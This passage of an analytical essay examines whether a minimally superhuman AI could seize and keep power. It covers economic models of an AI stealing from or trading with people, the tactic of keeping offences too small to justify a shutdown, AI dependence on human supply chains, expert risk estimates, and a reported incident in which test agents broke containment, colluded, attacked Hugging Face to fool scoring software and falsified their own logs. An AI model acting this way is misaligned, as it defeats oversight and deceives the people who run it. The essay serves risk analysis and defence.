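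This uncertainty explains much of the disagreement in Mowshowitz's poll, where respondents were almost evenly split over whether the AI could prevent rivals from emerging. Optimists tend to expect other AIs to help stop a takeover, while pessimists think they might join it. Developers could make the optimists' view more likely to be right by using different models for important work and for monitoring it, limiting communication between them, and rewarding systems that report a plot. Each measure would make joining a rebellion riskier for an AI that is unsure who else will take part.

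### When would a powerful AI choose to trade?

Even an AI that doesn't care about people might benefit from cooperating with them. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) models a superintelligence that gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and can either buy the zinc from the people who own it or steal it. Thompson considers four cases, which differ in what people can do about a theft.

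In the first case, people can punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity and computing power. The AI gains S from an unpunished theft and E from trade, but loses P if people punish it, with S > E > −P. A theft costs people H if they do nothing. If they recover the zinc and punish the AI, it costs them C instead. They will therefore punish a theft only if

C < H.

The AI anticipates this. If people would lose 4 by punishing it and 10 from the theft, their threat to punish it is credible, so the AI trades. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they put up with the theft, so the AI steals.

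In the second case the AI is too powerful to punish, but equally powerful AIs control other areas, and people can move some of their production there. The contest now repeats indefinitely. If the local AI steals everything, it gets S once and then a smaller amount, s, in every later period, because people have left. It can also "skim", taking a moderate amount, T, that leaves people just enough reason to stay. A discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the AI values the next period's gains relative to this one's. Skimming is at least as good as stealing if

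T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose S is 100, T is 60 and s is 20. The AI then skims rather than steals if δ is at least 0.5. With a δ of 0.9, skimming is worth 600 to it in total and stealing is worth 280. The result depends on people having a better alternative to the local AI, so Thompson assumes that the rival AI takes less than the local one would.

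In the third case, the AI has no rivals. People cannot punish it or leave, but they will produce less if it takes everything. The formula is the same, except that T is now a regular tax. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a lasting interest in a country's output has a reason not to plunder it. Thompson expects an AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expected to be retrained or replaced might not be patient, and Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could make powerful ones more predatory.

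The AI in the fourth case has no lasting stake and gets only one chance to take what people have. Here people move first. If they produce a large surplus, the AI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on. The AI can then steal what little there is, ignore them and gain I elsewhere, or pay in advance for zinc that they will make later. Its gain from the delayed trade is βE, where β measures its patience, so it pays in advance if

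β ≥ I/E.

If ignoring people is worth 30 to the AI and the zinc is worth 50, β has to be at least 0.6. Thompson adapts this case from a study of how producers in precolonial west central Africa dealt with stronger bandits.

| Case | Condition for the better result | If it holds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can punish the AI | C < H | The AI trades | The AI steals and people let it |
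| Rival AIs compete for people's output | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) | The AI skims and people stay | The AI steals and some people move to a rival |
| One AI without rivals has a long-term stake | δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s) | The AI taxes people | The AI takes everything and people produce less |
| One AI has no long-term stake | β ≥ I/E | The AI pays in advance | The AI ignores people, who live at subsistence level |

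Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is short-sighted. This conclusion depends on the order of payoffs Thompson assumes. In the second and third cases, the AI still does better by stealing from people who have little left than by trading (s > E), but in the fourth it does worse (E > I > s). If the fourth case used the earlier order, the AI would never pay in advance.

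### The case that fits a minimally superhuman AI

Only the first case resembles the position of a minimally superhuman AI in today's world, at least at the start. People can still switch off computers and freeze accounts, which Greenblatt's test also requires of human institutions. But Thompson assumes that people always notice a theft. Suppose the AI gains 100 from an unpunished theft (S) or 40 from trade (E), and loses 50 if it is punished (P). If people detect and punish a theft with probability q, stealing is worth 100(1 − q) − 50q to the AI on average, so it does better by trading only if q is above 40%. An AI slightly better than the best human groups might keep q below that.

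If thousands of businesses depend on an AI, shutting it down is expensive, so its owner may tolerate a good deal of misconduct first. An AI that understood this could keep each offence too small to justify a shutdown, although together the offences might matter a great deal. Companies and governments could make the threat of a shutdown more credible by committing in advance to stop a system after certain violations, even ones that seem minor.

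A more basic difference between theft and takeover is that people are still in power after a theft and can punish the thief. A successful takeover removes their ability to punish anyone, so the AI needs to fear punishment only if it fails.

The second case fits less well, because an escaped AI has no territory or customers to lose. AI companies already have a reason to treat customers decently, since customers can leave for a competitor, but today's competing systems belong to companies that governments can regulate.

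In the third and fourth cases, the AI has already taken over. An AI that taxed humanity forever would have done so even if the tax were moderate. These cases concern how people would live under such an AI, and do little to reduce its reasons for seizing power. In the third case, Thompson assumes that the AI gains more from taxing people than from trading with them (T > E), so an AI that could rule them would want to.

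The AI would also restrain itself afterwards only as long as it needed what people produce. If it could replace them with machines that made more zinc, s could exceed T, and even the most patient AI would take everything. Thompson suggests that people might still pay a self-sufficient AI to limit the damage it did to them, but it is hard to see what they could offer it.

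## Could it keep power while it still depends on people?

An AI that had beaten its opponents would still need many of them to keep its computers running. Chips need steady electricity, and somebody has to inspect and repair the power stations, cables and cooling systems. AI Impacts notes that AI processors last about five to seven years and that their replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Each step involves only a few companies, in different parts of the world, and their engineers learn much of the work through apprenticeship and experience.

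An escaped AI could ignore most of this at first. If it ran unnoticed on someone else's computers for a month, it would use existing chips and electricity that people were generating anyway. But to control humanity's future, it would have to stay in power for longer than its chips last. If an AI ruled the world for six years and then ran out of working processors, the survivors could take the world back. Supplies therefore matter much more for keeping power than for escaping.

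### If everyone dropped dead

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, proposed a test for when AI systems would no longer need people. A population of AIs would be self-sufficient if, after every human suddenly died, it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely with whatever chips, factories, power plants and robots it had. Cotra finds this a more useful milestone than AGI, a term so vague that people argue over whether AGI already exists.

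To pass the test, the AIs would first have to maintain what they had, using robots for all the repairs people do now. They would also have to grow. More efficient software would let them run more copies on the same chips for a while, but eventually they would need more hardware, and so more mines, chip factories, buildings and power stations. Cotra thinks sustained growth would also take new science and technology, as the AIs ran short of one material or power source after another.

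The test depends on both what AIs can do and what people have let them do. AIs that could run every power station might still fail it if people were running the stations. Cotra expects only a short delay between AIs being able to do a job and being given it, because AI companies and chipmakers would hurry to automate their own work. But the AI in the thought experiment is deployed in something like today's world, where the physical work behind AI still depends on people, so it starts a long way from self-sufficiency however good its strategy is.

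In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AIs will pass the test. Cotra thinks they more likely than not will within ten years. Lee, who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, puts the chance of that happening within twenty years at less than 10%. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

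Cotra and Lee disagree partly about why humanoid robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the software, in which case better AI would soon make existing robots more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Human hands are full of touch sensors and can make very precise movements, and a human body can work for decades, while a robot prototype might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Lee remembers watching sidewalk robots deliver lunches six years earlier and writing that they would soon be everywhere. The robots worked well, and the company behind them has grown a great deal, but they still aren't everywhere.

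Lee also asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on knowing which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AIs to do much of this work by then, since it is profitable, and that AIs may become good enough at learning by trial and error to work out the rest.

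Neither answer helps a minimally superhuman AI very much. It would benefit from automation only where people had already built it, and if it couldn't improve itself, its learning ability would stay roughly the same. Cotra's ten-year forecast assumes large increases in intelligence as well as steady automation of physical work.

### How many people would it need?

Cotra calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker milestones to matter more for policy. One is based on how many people a population of AIs still needs. She guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people, but she would like someone to map the whole production chain and track how the number changes.

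The number of workers an AI needs affects who could refuse to cooperate. An AI that needs ten million workers needs something like a functioning economy. If it needed only a few thousand, Cotra points out, a small group of willing or coerced people would become a serious concern. People could therefore lose most of their leverage long before the last human job disappeared.

Lee doubts that AIs that still needed people could get by with only thousands of them. Robots might do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but somebody would have to be there to do the rest, and the same is true of forests, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. He expects companies to keep pairing cheap, specialised machines with people who carry parts to them and repair them. Such automation could raise output enormously and still depend on millions of people.

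### What robots could do in late 2026

Cotra and Lee would both watch how many humanoid robots companies make and how well they work. Production is growing fast, though shipment counts differ too much to say exactly how fast. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that the market research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000 in the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives other counts for the same six months, including 19,100 worldwide and more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. The head of a Chinese industry body puts China's shipments at more than 40,000, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

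Even on generous assumptions, robots are years away from replacing tens of millions of people. If about 50,000 robots are made in 2026, production doubles every year and no robot ever wears out, the total would pass 20 million in 2034. With fivefold growth each year, about the rate IDC reported, it would do so in 2030. But if each robot lasted only a week, which is Lee's example of a machine too fragile to be worth buying, yearly doubling would not keep 20 million working at once until 2041. All three dates assume that a robot can do whatever the person it replaces did, which is far from true today.

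The best recent results come from factory work. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model yet for turning what a robot sees and is told into movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers with 96% success. The Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技 noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) that the company did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line. A failure rate of one in 25 may be acceptable when a person is nearby to pick up the bracket, but it would cause constant trouble in a factory with no people.

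Success rates vary widely by task. The model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time, took down a hanging mug and put it on a table 75% of the time, and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). An earlier model scored 0%, 29% and 0% on the same tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that Google DeepMind's July model could unscrew a light bulb 92% of the time but screw one in only 36% of the time. At those rates, it would succeed in changing a bulb about one time in three.

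General-purpose language models are even less capable when they have to control a body directly. Anthropic found that they mostly fail at driving a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. The simulated humanoid's poor results at household chores are consistent with this finding.

These limits may not last, because robots have overcome similar ones quickly. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a man who designed a test of everyday tasks, such as using a key and spreading peanut butter, that he thought would require robots with a sense of force. Robots beat the test within months using only cameras and simple grippers, and he says he "wildly underestimated" what was possible.

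But none of these tests involves anything close to running a power grid or a chip factory without people. The AI would almost certainly still need millions of people at the end of either the supervised day or the commercial year.

### Do long supply chains protect people?

One of the main disputes that followed Steven Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) was over how much safety people gain from an AI's dependence on them. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends the once common view that a small team might build a system that goes very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent. One commenter replied that much of the danger in such stories comes from the unstated assumption that a superintelligence could make logistics trivial.

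Without that assumption, the commenter argued, takeover would take longer and use more resources. An AI that disrupted civilisation badly enough to disempower people would also disrupt the trade and industry that supplied its chips and electricity. New technology might eventually remove the need for long supply chains, but the commenter expected this to take at least a year of real-world experiments, where failures use up time and materials. Until then, the AI would have to acquire physical resources while people could still notice and respond.

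Imperfect defences are much more useful against an AI that still depends on people. The commenter gave the example of defences that work 93% of the time, which many security experts would call useless because an attacker can keep trying. An AI that could make fifty independent attempts would have about a 97% chance of getting past them at least once, but that chance would be only 7% if one failure prevented any further attempts. An AI that can run only in large data centres, with the help of the people who maintain them, has much more to lose from being caught than one that could survive anywhere and might be able to treat its failures as practice. The commenter thought that this also made deals between people and AIs more promising.

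The opposing side in the discussion argued that an AI would not have to replace human industry before taking power. It could rely on that industry, and on people's work, until it developed a substitute. Stalin, for example, became dictator of the Soviet Union without superhuman intelligence, even though his rivals could in principle have jailed him and he depended on other people for electricity.

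The commenter accepted the example of Stalin but pointed out that he took years, already held a powerful office, and inherited a working state and economy. The commenter thought a successful AI takeover would probably look similar and would therefore give people time to respond. The two sides also argued about how long equipment would keep working if everyone died. The commenter conceded that, on the other side's assumptions, an AI could eventually rebuild an industrial base, though slowly and painfully.

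By the end, they disagreed more about how much time people would have than about whether an AI could take over. The commenter's side seems to have the better case on speed for a minimally superhuman AI, since it has no obvious way to come up with inventions that would let it skip years of industrial work. But time helps only if people know they are in a contest. Stalin's rivals had several years and used them badly, partly because many didn't see him as the main threat.

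### Depending on people without obeying them

An AI's dependence on people is a strong reason to doubt that it would wipe out humanity early on. Yudkowsky compares losing to a powerful AI with everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that if this happened in something like the present world, the AI would probably be destroying itself too.

The AI might believe that it could run everything alone, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. It could test them first, but people would probably notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own power grid more easily than they would notice that its good intentions were false. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND lists the ability to carry on without people as one of four things an AI would need to cause human extinction.

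The argument assumes that the AI cares about the long-term future, and AI Impacts allows that an AI might destroy itself along with everyone else, as some human murderers do. One reader complained that AI Impacts had overstated the difficulties because it hadn't approached them as an AI trying to solve them would. But the reader agreed that an AI seeking power would need people alive for some time, and thought it was an interesting question how long.

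Dependence is a much weaker obstacle to takeover, because rulers have always depended on the people they rule. Kings could not have fed their armies without peasants, but this rarely put peasants in charge. A peasant who refused to work faced punishment alone, and the king would hardly notice the loss of one peasant's harvest. Peasants could use the king's dependence against him only if large numbers of them refused together and held out longer than he could.

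The German occupation of the Netherlands shows how hard it can be to keep power while depending on the people being ruled. Germany defeated the country in five days in May 1940 and then governed about nine million people, largely through the existing Dutch civil service. It needed Dutch farms, factories and railways. In September 1944, about 30,000 railway workers went on strike to help the Allied advance. The Germans ran the trains they needed most with their own crews and blocked food shipments to the western cities. Around 20,000 people died in the famine that winter, and most of the country remained occupied until the following spring.

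Germany already had an army in the country, whereas a minimally superhuman AI would start with no soldiers of its own. It would depend on people, or on machines that people maintained, to enforce its orders and keep its computers running. If the enforcers refused to work, its rule could end much faster than if railway workers refused. People would have this advantage at least until robots could do the enforcing.

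Cotra nevertheless finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control while still relying on people for important physical tasks. Takeover here means control that people can no longer reverse, so it would not be complete while enough people could still end the AI's control by stopping work, even if they were all obeying for the moment. It would be complete once they had lost any realistic chance of acting together, which could happen years before the AI was self-sufficient. They would also have less hope of rescue than the Dutch had in 1944, because if the AI ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to free them.

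## What do recent incidents and expert estimates show?

Until July 2026, people debating AI takeover had few real events to cite. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

### The attack on Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 took part in the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

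The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. Many of them had tasks that an error in the test had made impossible. They soon worked out the right answers, but expected the scoring software to also check whether they had found them honestly. Most of the attackers seem to have been looking for information about how the scoring worked so that they could fool it. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

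Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the security footage that might expose them, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. The agents tampered with records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained false entries, though the ones they saw were small and easy to notice.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt in the attack and that the economic damage was minimal. However, the agents obtained data from Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026) notes in a shorter post about the investigation that agents also compromised OpenAI's infrastructure.

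It was not the only such case. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reports that OpenAI agents had earlier left roughly 18,000 posts on a little-used German programmers' wiki, where they traded answers. Researchers have since found at least ten other websites that agents used in a similar way. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents invented human identities and used them to deceive people. Moody argues that calling any of these agents "rogue" attributes human motives to software and hides more important issues. This objection is useful when considering takeover, because "rogue" suggests a wish for freedom or power that agents trying to pass a test may not have.

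### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had the message archive and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, mostly from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover how well the safeguards had worked or how far the break-in had gone.

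OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions.

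The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. According to Axios, one of these agents had taken part in the attack. Cotra said the investigators do not believe it deceived them but cannot confirm this. This is a small practical example of Carlsmith's worry about using untrusted AIs to guard other AIs.

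In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has said a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would try to trace the behaviour to particular training and ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances. Learning whether an agent would have done so willingly would tell us more about takeover than anything the six-day investigation could establish.

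### How close was it to the thought experiment?

OpenAI's containment failed even though the agents were below the minimally superhuman level. They were very good at hacking, but they organised an enormous effort around a check that apparently did not exist, and nothing they did suggests that they could plan better than the best human organisations.

OpenAI had turned off its safety classifiers, software that normally blocks dangerous requests and actions, to measure the models' full hacking ability. But it had not meant to relax the isolation, which also failed to contain the models. A minimally superhuman AI that wanted to get out would presumably have defeated the same isolation at least as easily. OpenAI has since tightened its precautions, so the incident is weaker evidence about the containment such an AI would face today.

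There is much less evidence that the agents wanted power. They had little reason to take over the world to pass a hacking test, and nobody has reported that they considered it. Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since most of their deception was aimed at the scoring software. Some of them did risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and passed unfinished projects on to other agents. Carlsmith's conditions for a rational takeover attempt include goals that extend far enough into the future. These agents came closer to that than a model that cares only about its own next answer, although they were still working towards a better way to cheat.

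The incident was also a weak test of the agents' ability to take over. They faced no determined opposition from governments and did not need to win supporters or pay for their own computers. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. An AI trying to take over would have to find a way to continue after its developer stopped running it.

The incident is better evidence about cooperation. Hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone divided up tasks, followed one another's requests and sometimes made sacrifices for the group. This makes it more plausible that copies of an AI would work together, which is the main advantage such an AI might have over a company like Microsoft. Two models took part, although one, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. But most agents had the same problem and stood to gain from the same solution, so their cooperation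 doesn't show that AIs with different goals would join a rebellion. At least one agent recognised that the attack was malicious and refused to take part.

### "More than 50% of the way"

Two days after the investigators' report came out, Cotra (2026) published a personal assessment, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She wrote that, compared with the "reward hacks" known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In a typical reward hack, a single agent gets a good score by cheating, for example by changing the test.

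Cotra's 50% is a distance along a scale that begins with the reward hacks of early 2026 and ends with a takeover, not the probability of a takeover. On 30 August, after readers had asked what she meant, she explained that she was measuring how many agents were involved, how well they cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their goals were, and how much they deceived.

She wrote that another jump of that size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company. She thinks the leading agents will probably be able to do this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. She finds it plausible that this could then lead to a takeover, as more capable models joined the hidden group and as the company, and eventually governments and armed forces, came to depend on AI systems the group controlled. She gave no date for the takeover.

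Cotra's scale mostly measures what agents are inclined to do, so being halfway along it doesn't mean half the obstacles are gone. The hardest ones may come last, when people know they have an opponent. The rest of the path also depends on better models and on people handing over more of their work. That could happen in the commercial year described earlier, particularly if the AI helps with research, but not in the supervised day. A ban on self-improvement that covered successors would block the AI from most of the path.

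Cotra also told Axios that concentrating only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. This is a good argument for changing the motives, but a weaker argument that containment must fail, because defenders will also have better AI by then. She also worries that later agents may hide their behaviour more carefully, so people might not get another warning this clear.

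### Could a swarm take over the internet?

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei imagined a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack but more capable. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought it might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and more as AI became more powerful if there were no adequate guardrails.

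This would be a disaster, but not a takeover of the world. People would still have their governments, armies and factories, and could disconnect or replace the hijacked machines, although this might be slow and extremely expensive. The damage Amodei had in mind is below the trillion-dollar threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, and even that threshold falls short of disempowerment. Amodei gave no probability. He said what such a swarm "could" do, assuming it was misaligned.

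Hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed with Amodei about the need to "pace the frontier". His agreement was about slowing the development of the most advanced AI and did not amount to endorsing the forecast. Both companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei made Anthropic's commitment permanent. That access might let evaluators answer some of the questions that OpenAI's terms excluded in August.

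The security specialists cited in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) were divided. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify considered taking over the entire internet nearly impossible and very expensive, because it consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people can invent any number of such plots if they don't have to explain how one would become reality.

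Others thought a swarm could be dangerous without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers. Jack Nelson of Ivanti said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption.

Dhamani suggested asking what "take over" means in practice, and doing so makes these views easier to reconcile. Disrupting many important services for a week is far easier than controlling every network indefinitely, so someone could consistently expect the first and dismiss the second. Amodei's essay moves between a claim about control and one about damage, and the damage claim is much easier to defend.

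Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised the most important objection for a contained AI. An ordinary botnet costs little to run, but an AI swarm needs models and a lot of computing power. If it uses a commercial model, the provider can notice and cut it off. If it uses an openly available one, somebody has to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we’ve never had on a botnet". OpenAI had this kind of control in July because the agents depended on its computers, but the attack still went on for more than a day. An AI that could obtain computing power elsewhere would also be harder to cut off.

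A Carnegie Mellon professor who specialises in AI security said the risk of AI "going rogue" is very real but the dire warnings are misplaced, according to CBS News' *Risk of AI "going rogue is very real"* (2026).

### What the published probabilities measure

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

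News reports differ slightly about what the researcher's 10% estimate assumes. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, adds the condition that proper safeguards are missing, and notes that the researcher considered the current risks low. The condition matters because a 10% chance if people fail to take precautions would be less alarming than a 10% chance that already accounts for the precautions they are likely to take.

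Hubinger's figure, like Carlsmith's overall estimate, covers the whole course of events, including whether people build dangerous AI and what it then tries to do. Some other recent estimates cover only what AI will be able to do. The table includes Cotra's and Amodei's warnings because people often quote them alongside the numbers.

| Who, and when | Estimate | Event | Period | Does it assume an attempt? |
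|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | No |
| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | Above 90% | Human extinction, if there is no aggressive policy response | None given | No |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | One in three | A superintelligence exists that is powerful enough to overthrow the government | One year | No; ability only |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Above 50% | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | No; ability only |
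| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% | The same as for Kokotajlo | Before 2029 | No; ability only |
| Cotra, August 2026 | "Likely" | Agents are able to keep a hidden presence inside an AI company | Six months | No; ability only |
| Amodei, September 2026 | No figure | A swarm is able to take over the internet | 6–12 months | In part; it assumes similar misalignment |

None of these is an estimate of the chance that a minimally superhuman AI would succeed if it tried to take over. Mowshowitz's poll probably comes closest, but it assumed an AI that was already loose on the internet.

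Nor can we work out an attempt's chance of success from the other estimates. Suppose we ignore the difference between extinction and takeover, and assume a 90% chance that a dangerous AI is in use within ten years. An overall risk of 10% could then mean a 20% chance that the AI tries to take over and a 56% chance that it succeeds if it does. It could also mean an 80% chance that it tries and a 14% chance that it succeeds if it does. Two people could therefore both give Hubinger's number while disagreeing about whether an AI that tried to take over would probably win.

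Estimates of ability have a similar gap. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote in November that if current trends continue and nobody slows down, AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, though they might not. Such an AI would probably be well beyond minimally superhuman in the ways that matter for takeover, so a forecast of its arrival doesn't help determine whether a weaker AI could take over.

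### Where the experts part ways

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for the reasons behind disagreements like these by analysing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many prominent AI researchers and executives. They used several language models to extract the speakers' conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated ones. They sorted the premises into five types: definitions, facts about the present, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, and values. Two people checked the extracted arguments for a sample of thirty speakers.

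Of the 1,943 conclusions in the interviews, 209 were about existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral). Koçak and colleagues paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, leaving out 40 pairs in which both came from the same speaker. In 7,526 of the remaining 9,182 pairs, or 82%, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. The figure was only 37% for jobs and 26% for AI's effects on human relationships. On those subjects, optimists and pessimists were often talking about different things, and both could be right.

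The two sides rarely disagreed about present facts. On existential risk, they disagreed mainly about forecasts and about cause and effect. Values mattered more in the debate about relationships, where people disagreed about whether friendship with an AI counts as real companionship.

The large number of pairs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. A single optimistic conclusion can appear in up to 106 of them, so one unusual guest can affect many of the results. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and existential risk covers more than takeover. But the main finding has some support from an earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months. That project also found that they disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, and they hardly moved closer to agreement.

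One comparison in the study is between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and a well-known optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from failures. LeCun expects countermeasures to develop alongside the threats, including personal AI assistants that block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. He also expects new discoveries to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require extremely complex software with no errors, and that people would get no second chance.

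Yampolskiy's conclusion is about controlling superintelligence forever, which is much harder than containing one minimally superhuman AI for a day or a year. Even if he is right, people could still succeed at the easier task. LeCun's argument depends on the defenders' AIs being loyal and about as capable as the attacker.

Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo's debate went beyond speed. They also disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people once the AIs greatly outnumbered and outthought them, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. The thought experiment sets aside AIs' motives, but disagreement about them may explain a good part of the difference between overall estimates of risk.

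The evidence about the speed of AI development is now better than the evidence about whether people will still be able to recover from AI failures. People recovered from the Hugging Face attack and learned from it, which gives some reason for optimism. However, the agents were trying to pass a test and had made little effort to prevent anyone from stopping them, so the recovery may be weak evidence that people could recover from an attack by agents that resisted.
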